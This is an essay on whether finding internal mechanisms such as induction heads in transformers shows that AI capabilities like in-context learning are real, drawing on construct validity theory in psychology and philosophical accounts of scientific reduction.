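# Whether finding internal mechanisms shows that AI capabilities are real

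## Capabilities as constructs, and what it means to find a mechanism

People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) describe models by their capabilities, such as reasoning or picking up a new task from a few examples. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from what the model does, usually on a benchmark, which is a set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a model to find the parts that produce a given behaviour, and they have succeeded for some behaviours. It is an open question how finding such a mechanism affects the claim that a model has a capability. It might confirm that the capability is a real feature of the model, require evaluators to change how they define it, show that there was no such capability, or settle nothing. Psychologists and philosophers faced the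 same problem earlier, when they asked what discoveries about the brain could tell them about attributes such as memory and intelligence.

In-context learning (ICL) is a useful example. Given the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", a language model will probably continue with "chien", even though the prompt doesn't mention French or translation and no one has changed the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it computes. Evaluators say that the model has in-context learning, meaning that it improves at a task from material in its prompt alone. Interpretability researchers have found components that seem to contribute to this ability, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,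 summarizes the finding as two attention heads that cooperate to implement in-context learning.

That line conflates a claim about a behaviour with a claim about an attribute. Researchers can show that certain heads make a model continue repeated patterns. The evaluators meant a broader attribute, which should show up across many tasks, including ones nobody has tried yet. Someone could accept everything the researchers found about the heads and still doubt that this behaviour amounts to in-context learning.

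### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced constructs as attributes that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show in test performance. Hunger is one of their examples. A researcher can measure it by hours since the last meal, but a theorist who defines hunger as the body's need for food will not equate the two, because an animal that has used more energy needs more food after the same number of hours. A capability construct is one that evaluators ascribe to an AI model based on its performance. In-context learning is an example. Few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few worked examples in the prompt, measures it in roughly the way that hours since the last meal measure hunger.

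Interpreting a score as a measure of a construct takes more evidence than using it to make a prediction. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the questionnaire predicts sweating. But a psychologist who says it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the questionnaire also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation and make ambition unlikely.

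In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) points out why the interpretation matters for AI. Evaluators borrow words such as "reasoning" from human testing, and readers take them in the human sense. Readers therefore expect a good reasoner to handle a complicated legal case and to have a decent memory and broad knowledge. A benchmark score alone does not justify these expectations.

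### Three accounts of validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the construct its users have in mind, but psychologists disagree about what that requires. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its place in a system of laws, which they called a nomological network. To say what anxiety is, a psychologist states the laws that describe how it relates to other constructs and how it shows up in things people can observe. A test measures the construct to the degree that its results fit the network, and psychologists can sometimes put bounds on that degree. Suppose theorists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative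 lower bound is 36 per cent, so creativity accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the variance. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the network or the experiment. Psychologists may change the network, but by doing so they are "in effect, redefining the construct". A mechanism would add another relation to the network. Cronbach and Meehl already allowed for claims that identify a construct with something in neuroanatomy or biochemistry, though in 1955 they thought these a minor class.

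Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from test scores, not to the test itself, and that a conclusion may be valid only for some people in some settings. A conclusion can be wrong because the test samples too little of the construct, or because the scores also reflect something else, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. The second problem is acute for language models, since their training data may contain the test items. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, held that the evidence testers need depends on the details of the interpretation they want to defend. In later work, Kane asked them to write out the interpretation as an argument, including every inference and assumption between answer and conclusion, and then judge how plausible each step is. Ambitious conclusions,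 such as those about constructs, need more support than modest ones. The US testing standards, quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. On this account, a mechanism is evidence about what a score means. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind people's answers might provide the most illuminating evidence, but did not require any single kind of evidence.

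The third account, from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. A barometer reading correlates with both air pressure and tomorrow's weather, but the barometer measures air pressure because air pressure moves the needle. Correlation alone would not show which of the two it measures. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that people who want to validate a test should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores, and stop studying the attribute's relations to other attributes. This conclusion suits interpretability research well, and a mechanism matters more on this account than on the other two.

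In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a causal account of differences between people does not carry over to the processes within any one person. They argue that researchers must represent an individual's processes explicitly to draw causal conclusions about that individual. Benchmarks mostly compare models with one another, whereas interpretability researchers usually study the internals of a single model. To connect a mechanism to benchmark results, researchers would have to show that differences in the mechanism between models cause the differences in their scores.

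Freiesleben doubts, at least for now, that the causal account suits language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Freiesleben considers the reply that interpretability could identify such an attribute, but finds the results too narrow. Researchers have located mechanisms for facts about places like Paris, for the Golden Gate Bridge and for addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. This objection is about the evidence so far, so better evidence could answer it.

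Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, partly because evaluators can build a much denser network than psychologists can. Psychologists struggle to put the same people through dozens of tests, but evaluators can run the same models on as many benchmarks as they like. They might start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human abilities, which links reasoning to working memory. Emotional intelligence, by contrast, should vary independently of reasoning. If a model then scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest can happen, either the benchmarks are bad or "reasoning" means something different for models, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores.

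### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and often seems to retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, but its activity, the numbers those weights produce from a particular text, changes.

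At each position in the text, an attention head computes a query (roughly, what to look for), a key (what the position offers to a search) and a value (what to pass on). It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to these weights. The result is information fetched from elsewhere in the text.

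All the components read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their output to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ stands for the tokens as they entered, and the other terms for what each layer's attention heads and MLP have written. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can pick out the contribution of a single head, take it away and run the rest of the model without it. Later components read the stream too, however, so taking one head away can change what many others compute.

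### Finding a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a definition from the philosophy of science, on which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains some phenomenon. In a transformer, the entities may be heads, MLPs or patterns of activity. Researchers usually represent a proposed mechanism as a circuit, a set of components and the connections along which information flows between them. On this definition, a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, which is why Williams and colleagues object to any sharp contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research. To explain anything by pointing to an internal part, researchers must show what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system, and they need a good description of that behaviour to do so.

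Behaviour alone, however, does not show which mechanism produced it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do such sums with simple carries, and a list of correct answers would not have shown that the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

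Sharkey and colleagues divide the search for a mechanism into three steps: researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Even the first step is difficult, because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to split a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the true one, and two teams could similarly divide the same network differently without either being wrong.

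Ablation disables a component, for instance by replacing its output with the average output, and can show that a behaviour depends on that component. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and can show that this activity causes a difference in the output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activity. It can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few active features, each of which is a direction in that activity. A feature can suggest what concept the model represents, but this still needs a causal test.

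### Vindicated, revised, eliminated or untouched

Once researchers have a mechanism, four things can happen to the construct. A mechanism vindicates a construct when it explains what people had been measuring and leaves their definition of the construct intact. Temperature is the standard example, and Cronbach and Meehl tell its history. People first judged temperature by touch. The mercury column roughly agreed with what they felt, different observers read it alike, and it made other regularities sharper, such as the fact that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory then explained these observations by the motion of particles too small to see. The concept of temperature survived, though people came to see touch as a poor way to measure it. The counterpart for in-context learning would be a set of components that explains improvement from the prompt wherever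 evaluators find it.

Many eighteenth-century scientists explained heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Their successors dropped caloric when the same physics explained heat as molecular motion. A mechanism eliminates a construct in this way when it explains the evidence and nothing in it fits the construct's definition. Temperature survived because people meant little more by it than a quantity that thermometers track, whereas caloric had to be a substance. Researchers would drop a capability for the same reason if the components behind a high score turned out, say, to look up memorised answers. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present.

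Revision lies between these, since researchers keep the construct but redefine or divide it. Doctors long recognised diabetes mellitus by outward signs such as sugar in the urine. In 1936 the British physician Harold Himsworth gave patients insulin with glucose and found that the insulin held blood sugar down in some but did little in others. Doctors kept the diagnosis but came to distinguish types with different causes. Cronbach and Meehl report a smaller case from testing, in which a psychologist named Lucas showed that a US Navy aptitude test drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. They were wary of revisions that psychologists make after seeing the results, and asked for fresh data to test each one, so that the new definition could not simply be tailored to the results that prompted it.

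Finally, finding a mechanism can give no reason to keep, change or drop a construct. This can happen because the mechanism accounts for too little of the behaviour, or because the construct concerns only what a thing does and the finding concerns how it does it. Birds fly with feathered forelimbs, bats with skin stretched over long finger bones, and insects with wings that have no bones. Anatomists worked this out without redefining flight or doubting that bats fly. An evaluator who uses "in-context learning" to mean only improvement from the prompt could take the same attitude to induction heads.

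## The case that a mechanism shows a capability to be a real cause

A realist about capabilities expects interpretability research to do for them what kinetic theory did for temperature. The argument goes like this:

1. A capability is real if something inside the model causes the behaviour from which evaluators infer it.
2. Researchers can identify what causes a behaviour by intervening on the model's parts, for instance by disabling one and seeing what changes.
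3. For some capabilities, researchers have intervened in this way and found the parts responsible.
4. So those capabilities are real, and researchers can now observe what evaluators previously had to infer.

The first premise comes from the causal account of validity that Borsboom and colleagues defend. In their paper on latent variables, the attributes that psychologists infer from test results, they explain why we can't avoid asking whether a capability exists by treating it as shorthand for a score. Anyone who says that a test underestimated someone's ability assumes that the person has a true level of ability that differs from the score. And if every test defined its own attribute, psychologists could not give two people different questions and compare the results, as they do with adaptive tests. Yet a good statistical fit does not show that the attribute exists. A researcher named Wood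 scored people's coin tosses as if they were answers to test questions. The results perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard way to explain test answers by a single underlying ability, although no ability produced them. If scores can't show whether the attribute exists, the realist has a good reason to look for an internal mechanism.

The first premise is too easy to satisfy. Everything a model does has an internal cause, so a model that had memorised a benchmark's answers would also have an internal cause of its high score. Borsboom and colleagues argue similarly that if "intelligence" is shorthand for whatever process led to a person's answer, it is trivially true and uninformative to say that intelligence caused the answer. The realist therefore has to add that the cause must fit what evaluators meant by the capability. The argument then depends mostly on the third premise, for which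 induction heads are the best-known evidence.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C D A, where each letter stands for any token. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one just before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream. At position 2, the stream then holds both the token B and the information that A came before it.

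The induction head then operates at position 5, on the second A. Its query matches positions that come just after an A. The key at position 2 fits because the earlier head has stored there the information that the preceding token was A, so the induction head attends mostly to position 2. The value at position 2 carries B, and the induction head copies it to position 5, where it raises the probability of B.

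An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because a head in the first layer compares positions using only the tokens at those positions, and nothing at position 2 yet indicates what came before it. The two-layer procedure is a rule rather than a table of common word pairs, since it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines induction heads by what they do when a sequence of random tokens repeats. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't be guessing from meaning.

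Researchers measure prefix matching with an induction score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a model a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens followed by the same sequence again, and compute for each head

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Here a with subscripts i and j is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j. The token at position N + k, in the second copy, first appeared at position k, so position k + 1 holds the token that followed it. For A B C D A B C D, N is 4 and the sum has three terms: the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. A head that puts all its attention in these places scores 1. However, the score doesn't measure copying. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads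 that attended to the right token without promoting it, so a high score alone doesn't show that a head is an induction head.

### The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues had a bolder hypothesis than that some heads copy. They proposed that induction heads are the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. To test this, they needed a measure of in-context learning that did not depend on a choice of tasks, and they used the fact that models predict later tokens of a text better than earlier ones. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The token-loss difference is

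$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where the two terms are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues called this the "in-context learning score" and subtracted the other way round. The name and sign used here come from Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, who wanted to keep the measure apart from few-shot accuracy. A difference of 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

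The study covered 34 transformers. Some were small models of one to six layers, either with MLPs or attention-only, and six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved snapshots of each model during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. They drew six arguments from the results.

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a short window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much. The models' mistakes changed too. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at finishing "Dursleys", which it had already seen. But it became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley"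 had followed "Mrs" both times before, which is the error an induction head would cause.

Timing alone cannot show which change caused which, so the second argument rests on an intervention. Olsson and colleagues altered some models so that each position's key included part of the key from the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the number α in training, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. This alteration performs the earlier head's function, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. The altered one-layer models showed the jump in token-loss difference, and altered two-layer models showed it sooner than ordinary two-layer models.

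The third argument, ablation, gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the token-loss difference. Ablations in small models with MLPs supported the same conclusion, but the effect of removing one head is harder to interpret in these models because an MLP may combine the outputs of several heads. Removing most other heads increased the token-loss difference, apparently because it made the model's ordinary predictions worse and so left more room for context to improve them.

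The other three arguments extend the case from small models to large ones. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head and also did more abstract work. When the model processed a sentence it had already seen in another language, one of these heads attended to the next word to be translated. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. In a two-layer model, the researchers had already worked out the copying algorithm from the weights and could find no plausible alternative. Finally, every measurement they could make gave similar results in small and large models.

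Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the description in two-layer models and published the results alongside the paper. Replacing the earlier head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, the simple rule recovered about 65 per cent, and matching two tokens in a row added another 10 points. The textbook description of the induction head is therefore good but incomplete, even for very small models.

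Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for the general hypothesis "preliminary and indirect". They had not ablated heads in the full-scale models and had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, so a coincidence in timing was weaker evidence. They also took seriously the possibility that, at that point in training, a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that help it use the context. Large models have room for many more of these mechanisms. Yin and Steinhardt later overturned part of this picture when they found that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector (FV) heads, whose output carries a compact code for the task shown in the prompt. The realist can still claim that induction heads cause literal copying, and most of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. But evaluators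 who credit a model with in-context learning usually mean that it can pick up a task from examples.

### Identical, realized or merely evidenced

Even when the causal evidence is good, "the researchers found the capability" can mean several things. The strongest reading is that the capability is identical to the mechanism, so that in-context learning, or at least the copying part of it, is the operation of these heads. On that reading, a model with no such circuit would lack the capability, however well it copied. But Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second design in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this design, the earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to whatever is there. Both designs predict B, so it would be odd to say that only one of them can continue a repeated sequence.

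The realist could instead identify the capability with any circuit that matches and copies. Olsson and colleagues already define induction heads in this way, by their effects. But the wider the definition gets, the closer it comes to describing the behaviour itself, and then the capability can no longer be the behaviour's cause. Freiesleben raises a similar objection to realists who identify capabilities with behaviour. A model's performance on tests of theory of mind (working out what others believe) may correlate with its performance on reasoning tests, but neither causes the other.

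A more defensible reading is that the mechanism realizes the capability. The mechanism makes it true that this particular model has the capability, and a different circuit may do the same job in another model. Borsboom and colleagues use "realize" in a related way for people when they write that a set of cognitive processes realizes a latent variable if those processes give rise to it. The GPT-2 result is not a problem for this reading. But the reading also weakens the claim that researchers can observe a capability. A researcher who looks at a circuit sees only attention weights and activity, and needs an independent account of the capability to recognise that the circuit realizes it.

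On the weakest reading, the mechanism is only evidence of the capability. The induction rule works for arbitrary tokens, so finding it in a model is a reason to expect the model to continue patterns that no benchmark contains. This is useful because any benchmark tests only a sample of cases. But it doesn't get the realist to the fourth step, because we would still only be inferring the capability from the mechanism, as we do from a score. The argument needs the mechanism to at least realize the capability. Olsson and colleagues' results support that for literal copying in small attention-only models, but for in-context learning in large models they offered the weaker kind of evidence.

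### Narrow mechanisms and broad capabilities

Freiesleben objects that the known mechanisms are too narrow. To answer this, the realist would have to show a robust mapping between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour that people associate with reasoning. Freiesleben puts the burden of proof on the realist because concluding from behaviour that a construct exists is a strong claim.

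The realist can answer that a narrowly defined mechanism may have a broad function. For example, the translation head satisfies a test about random tokens but also helps the model translate. However, Olsson and colleagues offered such heads as anecdotal examples and did not ablate them to see whether the model could translate without them. The FV heads are better evidence, because Yin and Steinhardt identified them on one set of tasks and found that disabling them also reduced accuracy on different tasks. A component that contributes to many unrelated tasks is much closer to what evaluators mean by a capability than a circuit for addition is. Whether anything comparable exists for reasoning remains an open question.

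Perhaps the realist should expect reasoning to have several mechanisms. Freiesleben notes that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats reasoning as a weighted composite of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism. Researchers might then find a mechanism for each task and count reasoning as explained. But the realist would have to give up the claim that reasoning causes the scores if it is a composite in the way that socioeconomic status is. Borsboom and colleagues contrast status with dominance in their paper on latent variables. Psychologists suppose that dominance makes people agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". A pay rise improves someone's status, but their status does not cause the pay rise, because status is only a summary of income, education and neighbourhood. Similarly, each ingredient of reasoning may be a real cause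 while reasoning itself is a summary.

A strict realist might accept this and stop ascribing reasoning to models. Freiesleben considers that too restrictive, since people find words like "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do, even if no single internal attribute corresponds to them.

### From one model to many

Finding the mechanism that realizes a capability in one model would explain how that model produces its answers, but not why it scores higher or lower than other models.

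Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This explanation involves perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence, because psychologists use that concept to account for differences between people. It would be a fallacy of division to conclude from those differences that intelligence acts inside Einstein, because that attributes to each member of a group something that is true only of the group. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets the patterns and the other because he can't rotate a shape in his mind. In simulations by Molenaar and colleagues, a model with only one or two latent variables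 fitted the data from a whole group very well, even though most of the simulated people had a different structure.

Borsboom and colleagues mainly warn against reasoning from the group to the individual. A realist who starts from a circuit reasons from the individual to the group and faces the same difficulty. For example, Bajaj and colleagues asked models to repeat lists of 14 letters in order, after several worked examples. Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, moved correctly from one letter to the next with a probability of 0.98. Disabling 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, whereas disabling 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Induction heads therefore clearly matter for the task within Llama. But Mistral and Gemma, the two models with the highest average induction scores (about 0.5, against 0.3 for Llama), did not reliably learn the task, while Qwen, which had the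 lowest average, did almost as well as Llama. Ranking these models by induction score would have put them in badly the wrong order, although four models are too few to establish a trend and an average over all heads may hide a few strong ones.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to change the mechanism directly by training pairs of models with the same amount of computation. One model saw only natural text, while the other also saw snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice, which were meant to encourage induction heads to form. At half a billion parameters, the snippets made these heads appear about two layers earlier, but the average score on 14 standard benchmarks rose only from 23.6 to 23.9. Disabling the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy on a set of simple few-shot tasks by 10.3 per cent in the model trained with snippets and by 14.6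 per cent in the other, more than disabling random heads did in either. Both models therefore used their induction heads, but the one trained with snippets depended on them less. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced redundant heads.

The token-loss difference has the opposite problem. Induction heads explain it better than they explain the other measures, but once a model has them, the difference is about 0.4 nats whether the model has two layers or 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts text far better, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. On the causal account of validity, variation in the attribute has to cause variation in the scores, and the scores of models with induction heads barely vary.

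Experiments can still support claims about differences between models. Olsson and colleagues altered the keys in their one-layer models, which changed whether a model could form induction heads but kept the rest of the design the same. The token-loss difference changed as a result. This is causal evidence about the difference between models that have the mechanism and models that lack it, but not about the difference between models that have more or less of it.

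AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists. Borsboom and colleagues call a construct locally homogeneous if the way one person changes over time matches the way people differ from one another. Height is an example, since a person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. For most psychological attributes, no one knows whether this holds, and a full test would require asking someone the same question repeatedly and wiping their memory each time. A language model with fixed weights can start every run with no trace of the last one. Researchers could therefore gradually weaken the induction heads in a strong model and check whether it starts to fail on the same questions as a model whose heads were already weaker. If it did, the mechanism would help to explain the difference in their scores.

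## Reducing psychology to neuroscience, and what reducing a capability would take

If researchers weakened the induction heads in a strong model and it began to fail on the same questions as a weaker one, they would have tied the capability closely to a mechanism. They could still disagree about whether the capability is anything more than the mechanism. Philosophers treat this as a question about reduction, and they have argued for decades about whether psychology reduces to neuroscience.

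Van Riel and Van Gulick (2025) explain in *Scientific Reduction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that reductionists usually believe in the thing they reduce rather than trying to debunk it. If thoughts are brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. Some philosophers also count replacing an old explanation as a kind of reduction, as when people stopped explaining mental illness by demons. Accounts of reduction differ in how they connect the higher-level description to the lower-level one, and therefore in how much of the higher-level description they keep.

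It helps to apply each account to the same claim about a capability, namely that longer context (the text a model has already read) lowers prediction loss. Evaluators take this drop as a sign of in-context learning, and the token-loss difference measures part of it.

### Deriving the higher-level law

Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction, most fully in 1961. On his account, one theory reduces to a more basic one if its laws follow logically from the basic theory's laws and bridge principles that link the two vocabularies. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* gives an example from cooking. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. If we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, we can derive the cooks' rule from chemistry. The standard scientific example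 is the derivation of the gas laws from statistical mechanics, with temperature linked to the average kinetic energy of the molecules.

A bridge principle might be a statement of what a word means, a convention or an empirical discovery. Besides a valid derivation, Nagel wanted the bridge principles to be well established and the basic theory to suggest ways to extend or correct the theory being reduced. Derivation alone would make reduction too easy, since every theory can be derived from itself.

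For the context claim, the basic theory would describe what a model's components do and what sort of text they read. Here is a simple derivation. Let q(n) be the share of tokens for which the last n tokens of text contain a useful repetition, meaning that the current token has occurred before and was followed by the token that is due next. Let a be the model's average loss where induction heads can copy such a repetition, and b its average loss everywhere else. With n tokens of context, the average loss is

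$$L(n) = q(n)\,a + \bigl(1-q(n)\bigr)\,b = b - q(n)\,(b-a)$$

A longer stretch of text contains every repetition found in any shorter stretch within it, so q(n) never falls as n grows. If copying helps, a is smaller than b, so the loss falls whenever q(n) rises. For example, if a is 1 nat and b is 3 nats, raising q(n) from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the loss from 2.8 to 2.4 nats.

The bridge principles are easy to state here because "context length" and "loss" already describe the model's input and output. They become harder to state once an evaluator says that the loss falls because the model learns in context. A bridge principle would then have to specify which internal structure "in-context learning" refers to, and the derivation above doesn't settle that. The derivation also assumes that a and b stay fixed as the context grows and that longer context helps only by adding repetitions, but neither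 is true of real models processing real text.

### Correcting the law, or replacing it

Lower-level theories often imply something slightly different from the original law. Galileo held that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, but on Newton's theory the rate rises slightly as the body gets closer to the Earth. Strictly speaking, the two contradict each other, so nobody can derive Galileo's law from Newton's theory. Paul Feyerabend and others objected that Nagel's account left no room for such corrections, although van Riel and Van Gulick think this misrepresents Nagel. Kenneth Schaffner made correction an explicit part of the account, so that scientists reduce a theory if they can derive a corrected version that closely resembles the original. He also accepts partial reductions, which are largely complete but have some exceptions or failures.

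The context claim needs correcting too. Repetition sometimes makes a model's predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues' model, for example, predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" and so did worse on "Mrs Potter". Many transformers also predict badly when a text runs far past the lengths they saw in training. A corrected claim, still recognisably the same, might say that within the lengths used in training, longer context lowers average loss on ordinary text, with smaller gains as the text goes on. To derive it, researchers would need to know how much each kind of component contributes on ordinary text, and Olsson and colleagues had ablation evidence about this only for small models.

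Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and John Bickle, building on work by Clifford Hooker, place reductions on a scale according to how much they correct the old theory. Scientists first derive an image of the old theory in the vocabulary of the basic theory, adding limiting assumptions if necessary, and then compare the image with the old theory. If the two match closely and the derivation needed no false assumptions, the reduction is smooth, and scientists can still accept that the things the old theory described exist. If they match only roughly, and only under false assumptions, scientists should replace the old theory. The standard example is the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Chemists replaced it with the oxygen theory, which explained burning without phlogiston. The Churchlands and Bickle have used this approach to argue that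 neuroscience may eliminate parts of psychology, not just explain them.

Vindicating, revising and eliminating a construct are roughly the top, middle and bottom of this scale. To help place the context claim on it, researchers could lengthen a text without adding useful repetitions and see whether the loss still falls. If the loss stayed flat, the best image of the claim would mention repetitions but not length. Researchers would then have reason to replace the claim, because length would have been only a rough stand-in for repetition. If the loss fell anyway, they could keep the claim about length but would have to look for mechanisms besides copying.

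Ronald Endicott objects that replacing a theory does not reduce it, and that the account of smooth reductions just restates Nagel's. I would add a practical problem. The scale doesn't mark where a corrected capability becomes a different one, so two researchers could agree on every correction to "in-context learning" and still disagree about whether to keep the name.

### Few laws to derive

Nagel, Schaffner and the Churchlands all assume that the higher-level science has a theory to reduce. Critics complained that this left out biology and neuroscience, which mostly lack theories of that kind, and the complaint applies even more to AI evaluation. Most capability claims ascribe an ability to a model ("this model can reason") or compare models ("this model reasons better than that one"), and neither kind of claim is a law. Scaling laws are an exception, but they relate a model's size and training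 to its loss, not to named capabilities such as reasoning. The context claim is unusual because it is at least a generalisation.

Reducing reasoning in Nagel's sense requires laws about reasoning to derive, and evaluators have not supplied them. Until they do, a failure to reduce reasoning provides little evidence about whether models reason. Freiesleben proposes building a network of laws linking capabilities. If evaluators established, for example, that models with better working memory also reason better, interpretability researchers would have a law to derive.

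### Locating a capacity in a mechanism

Mechanists such as Carl Craver, William Bechtel and Gualtiero Piccinini start with something a system does and explain it by the organised activities of its parts, without needing to start from laws. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich give the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Neuroscientists can trace the signal from the touch-sensitive neurons, through intervening networks, to the motor neurons and muscles. They can then explain each neuron's activity by its own parts, such as receptors and ions.

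Understanding a mechanism requires knowing how its parts work, as well as which parts matter. In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Van Bree (2023) imagines that neuroscientists have found four brain regions that process the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of language. Stimulating a region disrupts the task it performs, and the neuroscientists know the order in which signals pass through the regions. They would know where and when the brain processes language, but not how the cells in any region do it. Similarly, a researcher who knew only that ablating certain heads raises a model's loss would not know how those heads work. The account of induction heads goes further, because it describes what each part does and how the parts work together to match and copy tokens.

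Psychologists often explain a capacity without mentioning physical parts. Robert Cummins called this functional analysis: breaking a complex capacity down into simpler ones and saying how they fit together. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses an example from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Participants saw a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long either way. If they had stopped searching once they found a match, they should have answered faster when the number was on the list, so Sternberg concluded that they checked every number before answering.

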